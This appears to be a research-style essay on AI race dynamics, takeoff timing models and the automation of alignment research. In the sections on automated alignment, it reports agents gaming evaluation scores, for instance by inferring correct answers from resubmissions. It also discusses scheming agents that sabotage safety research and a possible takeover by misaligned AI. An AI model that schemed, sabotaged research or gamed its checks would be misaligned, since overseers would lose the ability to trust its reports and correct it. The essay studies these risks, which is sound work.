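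Competition limits how well outsiders can check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason for redacting most of the best evidence, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing detail can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version called a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

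METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes strong feedback more plausible, but a doubling before the takeoff period doesn't show that research will become ten times as fast during it.

### From research shares to arrival dates

In Gan's racing scenario, each developer spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers, so safety gets about 9 percent of research compute. Anthropic's share was about 6 percent in a sample week in July 2026, although the company classified work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally.

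A developer in the model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. To find out how long that takes, Gan uses the fact that getting from 0 to 1 requires a fixed total amount of research. At a research share of *x* percent, the amount done in *T* months is proportional to √*x* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1), because research capacity doubles every year. A share of 50 percent finishes the job in 18 months, so for any other share

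2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

If the developer halves its share to 25 percent, √(50/25) is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828. Their product is 2.586, so 2^(*T*/12) is 3.586. *T*/12 is therefore 1.842, and *T* is 22.1 months.

Halving the compute used for research delays arrival by only four months. Research slows to 71 percent of its previous pace, which would stretch 18 months to about 25 if nothing else changed. But a slower developer does its later research with more chips, which recovers more than three of the extra months. Substantial delays therefore require very large cuts. To take 30 months, a developer would have to cut research from 50 percent of its compute to 7.7 percent.

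### What a month of delay is worth

In Gan's model, safety research accumulates and makes every later system less dangerous. Each month of it at the usual 5 percent share lowers the hazard at all later capability levels by about 8 percent, and a year lowers it by about 64 percent. Gan chose this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project suggested 40 percent as an example of what strict risk assessments might achieve, and Gan assumed that a year's pause would achieve the same.

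In the model, risk comes from training stronger systems, whose properties nobody yet knows, and from using already capable systems, which adds some risk every month. At full speed, each source contributes half of the total risk. A delay lets developers take the same training steps with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them for longer to the risk from systems they already have.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over every month, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At racing speed, *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent. If all three developers took one more month, their extra knowledge would lower *H* by about 0.108, while the longer exposure would raise it by about 0.026. The net reduction, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.083. Gan calls this the "value of a month" and quotes it as 8.3 percent. The extra month would lower the probability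 of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

Later months are worth less because there is less danger left to remove. If safety knowledge didn't build up at all, a month would have a negative value, and developers wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### Why a racing developer refuses the month

A developer that arrives later loses in two ways. First, its money comes later and so is worth less. Gan discounts the future at 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month.

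The second is a better chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership. Suppose the prize is worth 3 and each developer is worth 1 without it. Three evenly matched developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so each has an expected value of 2. Arriving one month before the others raises a developer's chance from 33.3 to 35 percent, which increases its expected value by 2.5 percent, to 2.05. With discounting, being a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent.

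If one developer delays alone, the total hazard falls by only a third of the value of a month, because the other two continue at full speed. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if that third is at least 2.75 percent, so the value of a month must be at least 8.25 percent. Gan calls this threshold the developer's hurdle and rounds it to 8.3 percent.

The hurdle has three parts:

- **Discounting** contributes 0.25 percent.
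- **The hazard externality** contributes 0.5 percent. One developer's delay makes the other two safer as well, but it ignores their benefit. Even without a prize for speed, it would only wait if the value of a month were 0.75 percent.
- **The contest** contributes 7.5 percent. This is the 2.5 percent gain from better odds, multiplied by three because one developer's delay removes only a third as much hazard.

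If a common rule delays all three developers by a month, nobody's odds of winning change and the hazard falls by the full value of a month. The only loss is from discounting, because the payoff comes a month later. The industry should then accept any month of delay worth more than 0.25 percent, while a racing developer's threshold is 33 times as high.

### What the race costs in months

Gan compares the race to a common rule and to two hypothetical cases that each remove one of the forces behind the race. In the "no contest" case, developers still decide separately, but arriving early doesn't help them win. In the "no hazard externality" case, they still compete for the prize, but each takes full account of the danger from its own research.

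| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay capped at 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(Gan doesn't report the 37 months, which follow from the arrival formula.)

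In this scenario, the race takes away 51 months, almost all of them from the first half of the capability gain. That half takes about 64 months under the common rule and 15 in the race. The second half takes just under five months under the rule and three in the race. The rule would therefore give developers 49 more months with systems near the start of takeoff, but less than two more months with the most capable ones.

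This hardly matters in Gan's model, because safety knowledge builds up at the same rate whichever systems researchers can study. It would matter a great deal if researchers could learn the most important lessons only from the later systems. For this reason, the AI Futures Project criticises rules that hold the research share constant. One of its alternatives is to let companies use an AI system for AI research only if the system finished training at least nine months earlier. Such a rule would slow the later stages more and have larger effects if takeoff were fast.

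The 69 months also depend on the common rule's goal, which is to maximise the developers' combined value. That goal leaves out patients waiting for cures, which would favour going faster, and other people's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour going slower. A research share of 0.06 percent is also close to a pause. The industry would wait almost six years while its compute grew about 2,900-fold, and it is hard to see who would keep paying for those chips if the systems barely improved.

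The version with a 12-month cap is easier to imagine as a policy, and it still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points. Amodei hopes for a similar amount of time, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

### How much of the gap comes from the contest

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. The share of that reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the reduction.

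The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. When a developer's own delay removes only a third of the hazard, every advantage of speed, including better odds of winning, counts three times as much. Removing either force first therefore also removes part of the other's effect. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, which attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

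The order in which the two forces are removed matters less for the number of months than for the probabilities. Removing the contest adds 37 of the 51 months if it is removed first and 32 if it is removed second. Either way, the contest accounts for most of the lost time in this scenario, but its share of the lost safety is much less certain. A policy that changes only one of the two forces would leave part of the problem. Gan finds that both would be removed if developers immediately published all their capability findings.

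### A contest fitted to an assumed speed

The 50 percent research share is an assumption, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest to it. At that share, the value of a month is 8.25 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest had to account for the other 7.5. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if everything else in the scenario were right, but it can't show that the contest is that strong in reality.

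These results depend on the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the value of a month at the same research share is only 1.7 percent. The contest has to account for about 1 percent, so a year's lead would multiply a developer's odds by about 1.1 instead of 2.5. A common rule would stretch the takeoff period to about 48 months, and the race would take away 30 months instead of 51. On average, the contest would account for 44 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability, so the hazard externality would be the larger cause.

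The contest can't be fitted if the danger is below about 11.8 percent. A month of delay is then worth so little that discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers past a 50 percent share, which leaves nothing for the contest to explain. The danger could plausibly be that low. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

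The fit also fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because the same danger is then concentrated in fewer months and each additional month of exposure adds more of it. When takeoff shortens from 18 months to nine, the benefit of the safety knowledge gained by waiting a month rises slightly, from 10.8 to 11.0 percent, but the danger from exposure rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent a month. Developers facing rivals with a 50 percent share would do better either to almost stop or to go as fast as they could. The fit fails as well if a 12-month pause leaves the probability of catastrophe above about 49 percent, or if more than 79 percent of the hazard comes from using existing systems.

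The race can persist even when the fit fails. If Gan keeps the original strength of the contest and shortens the full-speed takeoff period to nine months, developers put all the compute they can into capability research and finish in seven months. Under the common rule, they would take 63 months.

How long racing developers take depends heavily on how much an early arrival counts and how many developers compete. They take 29 months if an early arrival counts half as much, and less than 15 if it counts twice as much. Two developers take about 28 months, while four or five take less than 15. Better safety research also makes developers hurry. If each month of it produces 25 percent more knowledge, the risk at the old speed falls from 75 to 63 percent, but developers raise their research share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

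### How long takeoff might last

The 18 months are only the AI Futures Project's example. Gan reports that the group's own forecasting model gives medians of 9 to 18 months for the same period, depending on the forecaster. Its 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. So people who expect takeoff to last about a year can still think a much slower one is possible.

Evidence from 2026 has led some observers to expect AI research to speed up quickly. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on AI-led research that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to hand over as the earlier ones. Anthropic's test of research judgement gives a reason to doubt that, because Claude seldom improved on good human choices.

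Anthropic says progress could slow if larger models bring smaller gains, if good research judgement requires a new idea that more compute can't supply, or if chips and electricity run short. It considers a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off.

A milder limit has already appeared. The parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole, which is known in computing as Amdahl's law. As Claude wrote more code, the people who reviewed it became the bottleneck. If a fifth of AI research couldn't be sped up at all, research could never become more than five times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest.

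In Gan's equations, takeoff lasts about 21 months instead of 18 if the feedback reaches only fivefold instead of tenfold. The difference is small because most of the time passes early, before the feedback is strong. If compute stopped growing at the start, takeoff would last about 32 months, or about 40 with both limits. A takeoff of ten years would require something more drastic, such as a missing idea that neither people nor AI could find for years.

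A slower takeoff wouldn't remove the effect of competition. When Gan doubles the full-speed takeoff period from 18 months to 36 and refits the contest, a common rule lengthens it to 84 months, so the race still takes away 48. But even developers who raced would have twice as long, and the second half of the capability gain would take more than the three months it takes in the 18-month scenario.

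## Which alignment work AI labour can speed up and which needs calendar time

In Gan's scenario, racing developers cover the second half of the capability gain in three months. Human researchers could finish little alignment work in that time, but the AI systems that speed up capability research can do alignment research too. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI matching the top human experts in the field could work much faster than they do, and so keep pace with automated capability research. According to *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, using AI for alignment research is central to the plans of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

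### What holds the work up

One way to tell whether AI labour can speed up a piece of work is to ask whether a thousand more good researchers would finish it sooner. They would if the work is labour-limited, like writing the code for an experiment, but not if it is time-limited, meaning that most of it is waiting. Most projects include both kinds of work.

| What the work waits for | Example | What more AI labour can do |
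|---|---|---|
| Labour | Inventing and coding new training methods | Almost all of it |
| Computing power | Trying a method on a full-size model | Design cheaper experiments, though the agents need chips too |
| Experiments of fixed length | Watching an agent work alone for a week | Run several at once |
| Evidence from use | Learning how people come to rely on a system | Simulate part of it |
| Human understanding | Working out why a new method succeeds | Explain and summarise |
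| Institutional decisions | A government agreeing to help protect a model from theft | Draft proposals |

Anthropic ran into the problem of fixed-length experiments when it tested whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It therefore supported a long trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, but the results were still ambiguous. When Anthropic (2026) revised its voluntary safety policy in February, it explained that more powerful models are available before such studies end.

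A trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), shows why such trials take months. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They attempted five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. AI could have helped to plan the trial and analyse the data, but it could not have shortened the novices' eight weeks of laboratory work to a few days.

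An alarming result can still be useful when it arrives late, because if novices could do something dangerous with last year's models, they can probably do it with this year's. A reassuring result goes out of date, because it covers only models weaker than the ones now in use. These trials test misuse rather than alignment, but a study of how an agent behaves over weeks of unsupervised work would have the same problem.

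Anthropic also reported that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from the most capable state hackers. RAND said this level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer would have to wait for that help even if it had a million AI researchers.

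### Why the slow steps set a floor

Suppose an alignment project takes 12 months, and AI can do nine months of the work ten times as fast but can't speed up the other three. The project then takes 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 months, so it is only about three times as fast overall. Even if AI did the nine months of work a thousand times as fast, the project would still take slightly more than three months, again because of Amdahl's law.

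If all capability research became ten times as fast, developers would make 39 months' worth of progress at the old pace during those 3.9 months, compared with 12 months' worth during the same project before the speed-up. Alignment research would fall behind despite being three times as fast as before. But capability research also has slow steps, such as long training runs. If these limited it to about a threefold speed-up too, alignment research would keep up. Whether alignment research falls behind therefore depends on which kind of research involves more waiting.

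Three one-month tests take one month if researchers run them side by side, but three months if they need each result to design the next test. The minimum time for the work is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Developers can reduce the time still needed once takeoff begins by starting long studies earlier, as long as the systems available then are similar enough to the later ones.

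### What AI agents have achieved in alignment research

Several experiments in 2026 tested how much of the labour-limited work AI can already do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a problem that stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the small one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

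Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The agents developed their methods on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and the methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. When the researchers tried two of them on mathematics and coding, the best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance, so the success on small models left them with more work to do on large ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw enough information out of the larger model, rather than that the method can't work at that scale.

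The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could change one answer, resubmit the whole set and infer the correct answer from the change in its score.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing their results. For all ten, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

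Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of the agents' advantage is therefore luck. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and more labour speeds up work like trying 150 methods.

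Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65 percent on automated audits of the ten faults, against 72 percent for the released model. The audits covered only those faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

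Quick feedback made this pace possible. Each method took about half an hour to train on one chip, so an agent could try about 30 in two days. If each test took three days, an agent that learned from each result before trying the next method would need 90 days to try 30. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only when agents work for days. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

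Someone also has to decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents from a human idea didn't improve the results. The two findings are compatible, because Chen's agents could use a score to identify good ideas, while an agent designing a benchmark has to decide what a good score would mean.

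### Whether the research can be trusted

If AI agents help judge whether the next generation of AI is safe, a mistake in their work can affect every generation after it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). In the plan they consider, people first confirm that one generation of agents isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. Those agents then help assess the next generation, which helps assess the one after that. If each assessment had a 95 percent chance of being right and nobody corrected the mistakes, there would be only about a 60 percent chance that ten in a row were right.

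Scheming AI agents could sabotage alignment research or hold back their best ideas. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, describes two tests for sabotage. One gives a model opportunities to sabotage safety research, and the other places it in a project where sabotage has already begun, to see whether the model continues it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent schemes. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system a real chance to seize control and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the real case. People are bad at some of these judgements. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. They may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving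 a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test. Later results expose errors like these in most sciences, but in alignment the result that exposes an error could be a catastrophe.

More research doesn't necessarily help if it all depends on the same assumption. Suppose ten studies look for scheming, and each has a 50 percent chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1 percent. Now suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and all ten studies would miss the scheming if it were wrong, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 10 percent. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, so a thousand copies may provide much less evidence than a thousand human researchers with different training.

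One reply is that checking research is easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. But both groups' agents worked on problems with a measurable score, and those in Chen's study were not trying hard to avoid detection.

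Carlsmith thinks research that is easy to check can help with research that is hard to check. People have a good record of judging experiments and a much weaker one of judging philosophy or predictions about the distant future, and alignment research involves both. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for judging the less checkable work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reach the same results. If a way of questioning the AI worked in that test, it would deserve more trust on questions whose answers nobody knows. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such tests are worth running, but no one can directly measure whether a method still works on questions that no one can check.

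Another reply is that developers can use earlier models they already trust. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is early evidence that a model can improve a slightly stronger one. The two scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The approach depends on gaps staying that small, and a developer in a hurry has less time to check each new model before using it to build the next.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research, but still considers extra time extremely valuable and thinks a frantic effort during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

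### Spending a lead on safety

Agents that can do alignment research can usually do capability research too, so a developer has to choose how to use them. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* questions whether companies will choose alignment. Competition affects that choice because only a developer far ahead of its rivals can move its agents and chips to safety for a while and still be first.

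Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, imagines about ten years for safety work if countries cooperate closely, and one to three years if only the US government acts. If only the leading company is willing to slow down, it can use its lead over competitors, which is two to nine months. If even that company is unwilling, a small team inside it has to do what it can with limited computing power.

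The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. But the group's supporting material also covers the case where a responsible company has a lead of only 1 to 12 months. According to the summary in *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the company should keep improving its AI until the AI can take over both AI research and safety research, then pause and spend most of its lead on making that AI trustworthy.

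A company that pauses late gets more help from AI and can study more advanced systems. The roadmap doesn't recommend going further before the pause, because human understanding would probably become the bottleneck. Smarter agents would produce results faster, but the company would have to hold them back until people understood the work well enough to trust it. The company should also save part of its lead so that the AI systems that take over the work don't have to rush.

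The length of the pause depends on how quickly a rival can catch up, which may differ from how far behind it is. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused, because it progresses at half the leader's speed. The 12-month alignment project that AI shortens to 3.9 months would fit easily into that pause. If the rival needed only one month, the project wouldn't fit however many agents the leader had, because the slow steps alone take three months.

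A lead also shrinks if both companies pause. In the same scenario, if only the rival restarted after both had paused for two years, it would need less than six months to catch up.

Even a year's delay may be too short. Gan calculates that keeping the danger at roughly 1 percent a month throughout takeoff would require at least 17 months of safety research, even if developers devoted all their compute to it. An 18-month takeoff with a year's delay lasts 30 months, which leaves some room for capability research. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and no division of compute could meet both the safety limit and the 30-month deadline.

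When a rival is only a month behind, a leader that pauses for four months loses its lead after the first month. For the other three, the most capable AI belongs to a company that may be less careful, so the pause does little to delay the first dangerous system. The roadmap still discusses pausing. The company would let its rivals pass, put all its effort into safety research and offer the results to whoever was ahead. This would show governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously, but the new leader might not use the research, and according to the roadmap, chief executives are likely to resist the idea. Even for a company that has a lead and uses it well, the roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, because so few months are available.

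## When rivals hold back, and whether developers are in a race at all

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead within months, but its rivals might pause too if they saw it stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*. Their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), examines whether companies that care only about profit could hold back without government intervention.

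### How much danger it takes to slow two rivals

In the later paper's model, two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A year of racing adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with. It rises by *g* units a year whatever the companies do, where *g* is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, both companies face a risk of disaster that may grow with its distance from the threshold, and a disaster ends both companies' profits permanently. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

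Each company's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races. Because α is larger than β, both earn more if both race than if neither does.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a company always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may go a little further and then waits for its rival or for safety. Once the companies are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance at the threshold's speed, *g*. If they are level with each other but slightly above the threshold, they pause, and if they are far above it, they race.

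Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing adds 60 percentage points to a company's annual profit growth, a racing rival subtracts 40, and safety advances at half the companies' top speed. Profits then grow by 20 percent a year if both companies race and by 10 percent if both keep to the threshold. Suppose also that the companies discount future profit at 25 percent a year.

If a profit grows at rate *k* forever and a company discounts it at rate *r*, it is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) times the current yearly profit. A constant hazard λ (lambda) lowers expected profit just as a higher discount rate would, so it adds to *r*. For two companies that start level on the threshold, the two strategies are worth:

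- if both pace, 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- if both race, 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by slowing down together, 10 percent a year in the example. Pacing is better for both companies when the hazard it avoids is larger than this growth rate. If the hazard rises with the distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing would be worth the same.

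The same condition decides whether pacing can be an equilibrium. If two companies start level, one that races is always at least as advanced as its rival, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever the rival does. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either company can therefore do better than joint pacing by racing, and pacing is not an equilibrium.

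In the example, racing remains an equilibrium past that point, until the effective hazard exceeds 30 percent a year. That is the growth, (1 − *g*)α, that a leader gives up by slowing down when its rival doesn't. The table gives the value of each strategy in years of current profit.

| Effective hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing only |
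| 20% | 6.7 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 40% | 6.7 | 2.2 | Pacing only |

At 20 percent, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different numbers in which joint pacing from a level start is worth 16 percent more than joint racing. If a company with a small lead slowed down until its rival caught up and then raced again, it would end up 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout, so it doesn't slow down.

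Companies also hold back only if safety hasn't fallen too far behind. With a constant hazard of 20 percent in the first example, level companies pause only if they are less than about one unit above the threshold. Beyond that, safety would need more than two years to catch up, and the companies prefer to keep racing. Two companies that race from the threshold pass this point after about two years, so a race can go on long enough that neither company would still choose to pause.

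In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the companies' top speed instead of 50, the two cutoffs would fall from 10 and 30 percent to 4 and 12 percent, and a 20 percent hazard would be enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research leads racing developers to hurry. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can advance without risk as long as they stay at the threshold, so they give up less speed by holding back when the threshold moves faster. Gan's developers face some danger at every stage, and better safety research can reduce what they expect to lose by hurrying.

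The realistic outcome depends on how dangerous a race is. A 75, 25 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff corresponds to an average hazard of about 92, 19 or 7 percent a year. In the example, only pacing would be possible at 92 percent, both pacing and racing at 19 percent, and only racing at 7 percent. But the cutoffs rise in proportion to how fast profits grow, and profits could grow much faster during a takeoff than they do in the example.

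Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that both companies know the hazard. Real companies may disagree about it, and a company that dismisses the danger has no reason to slow down. On the other hand, the companies in the model count only their own lost profits in a disaster. If they also cared about other people's losses, they would hold back at lower hazards. More danger encourages restraint in this model, unlike in Tan's, because each company can see what the other does and respond.

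### When it helps to know what a rival is doing

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it, and assume that rivals see the system only when it is deployed. A company that secretly starts racing can build up a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead even though its rival starts racing too after finding out.

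In the first example, with a constant hazard of 20 percent a year, restraint holds for lags of up to about 3.6 years. At 12 percent it holds only for lags of up to about eight months, and at 10 percent it doesn't hold with any lag. At 30 percent or more, it holds however long the lag is. Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. The calculation assumes internal systems are harmless until release, although they can do damage during testing.

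*Racing to the precipice* finds that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, which appears to support the opposite advice. But the teams in that model choose their precautions only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep observing each other's progress and can change speed at any time, so each can slow down on condition that the other does too. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach agreements.

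What a company reveals therefore matters. A public ranking of released models shows how close two companies are, which can encourage the weaker one to cut corners. An evaluator inside a company can find out whether it is speeding up, which lets a rival hold back on the condition that the company does too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using such evaluators to shorten the lag before rivals find out. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* article.

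In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops can never restart. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard outweighs the extra profit from advancing while the rival stands still. Each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and want to stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing forever is also an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to happen eventually.

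If the companies can't fully observe each other, though, each would prefer to stop second. Faster detection reduces the downside of waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. If the companies only partly trust each other, the temptation to wait can prevent them from stopping early, until detection becomes so fast that waiting is no longer worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make restraint harder before further improvements make it easier. This is less of a concern if companies can end the pause, because a company that stops first can resume if nobody follows.

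Gan considers much fuller openness, in which developers immediately publish all their capability findings. They then work from the same frontier and finish at the same time, so no developer can improve its chance of winning by doing more research.

The shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. One developer's extra research still adds only a third of the hazard that would result if all three did the same, but it now brings that developer's profits forward by only a third as much too. The added hazard and the earlier profits are then in the same proportion as under a common rule, so developers would choose the same pace as under that rule.

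In practice, publication falls short of this. Developers often release findings late, which gives them a head start. At the contest strength Gan assumes, a six-month head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Developers also keep some research private, and even those who let anyone download a model's weights don't necessarily reveal how they trained it. What they do publish also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

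Some findings spread without anyone publishing them. Writers in Lawfare point out that competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so a company that races ahead often speeds up its rivals. This copying reduces the reward for being first, but it doesn't let every developer catch up with the leader, because it still takes time. It also makes it harder for the leader to gain time by racing, since its extra progress helps its rivals.

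### Whether the United States and China are racing

All these models assume that companies gain by being ahead. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the dangers of talking about a race as well as those of an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented people and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership. But to encourage collaboration, they looked for other ways to describe the effort to build powerful AI.

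Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, later took a stronger position in *The most dangerous fiction*. He described the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

Much of the evidence concerns what the Chinese government wants from AI. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. The government's main aim is to spread AI through the economy, partly to reduce its dependence on cheap exports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI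 or superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it.

Spending in China also suggests that the country is not racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market launch, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

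American companies have also used the story of a race with China to their advantage. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

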